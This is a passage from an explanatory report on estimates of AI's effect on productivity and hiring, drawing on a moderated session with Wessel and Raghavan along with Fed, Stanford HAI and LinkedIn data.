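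Estimates of AI's current effect on productivity vary widely. Among those Stanford HAI lists, the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity at 0.01 percentage points, while the St. Louis Fed estimates that AI has raised labor productivity by 1.1% to 1.3%. The two aren't strictly comparable, because total factor productivity also accounts for equipment. The St. Louis Fed's estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they save. Those reports call for caution, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI was helping them.

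A former World Bank economist asked whether researchers now had a framework that gives consistent answers about tasks, occupations and productivity. Raghavan said they were still struggling. Many frameworks test AI on a single task in one attempt, while real work has many steps that affect each other. Even if AI instantly did all six exposed tasks in the earlier bookkeeper example, the other four would still take as long as before, so output per hour could rise to at most two and a half times its old level. If the bookkeeper also had to check the AI's entries, the gain would be smaller. The 60% exposure score doesn't account for how steps affect each other, the time the other four tasks take, or the time spent checking.

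The third questioner, who runs a startup, asked whether AI was affecting offshore workers before American ones. Wessel followed up by asking whether the effect might show up "in Bangalore, more than in Baltimore." Raghavan said hiring in India was doing well, even for software engineers, and better than in the United States.

The January report supports him only in part. LinkedIn found hiring in India 40% above its pre-pandemic level. But the growth came from firms with 200 or fewer employees, where hiring was 41% higher in July 2025 than in July 2019. At firms with more than 10,000 employees, it fell 17%. Large firms do much of India's offshore work, so the questioner may have been partly right, although large firms cut hiring even more in the United States, by 39%.

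### After the April session

Wessel's later work on the subject includes an overview of the forces affecting America's fiscal future, which he wrote with four colleagues and Brookings published on November 17, 2026. It followed a June conference on the same theme, organized by the University of Utah and Brookings, where Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner presented *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). The available record does not establish that Wessel moderated a session at the conference.

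In April, Wessel noted that large-scale job losses hadn't appeared. In the August update of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still saw no widespread displacement linked to AI through June, but young workers in exposed occupations had fallen further behind.

Stanford HAI puts US productivity growth at 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, but that doesn't show whether AI is responsible. The figure is consistent with Wessel's view that AI will raise productivity over time, but also with a much smaller effect from AI, since Jefferson had attributed most of the pickup since 2020 to pandemic-era investment and new companies.

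Weak productivity growth wouldn't rule out AI replacing workers either. Suppose AI took over 1% of the work in an economy over three years, and the people who had done it found no other jobs. The same output would then take 1% fewer hours, so output per hour would be only about 1% higher. That is roughly a third of a percentage point a year, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide.
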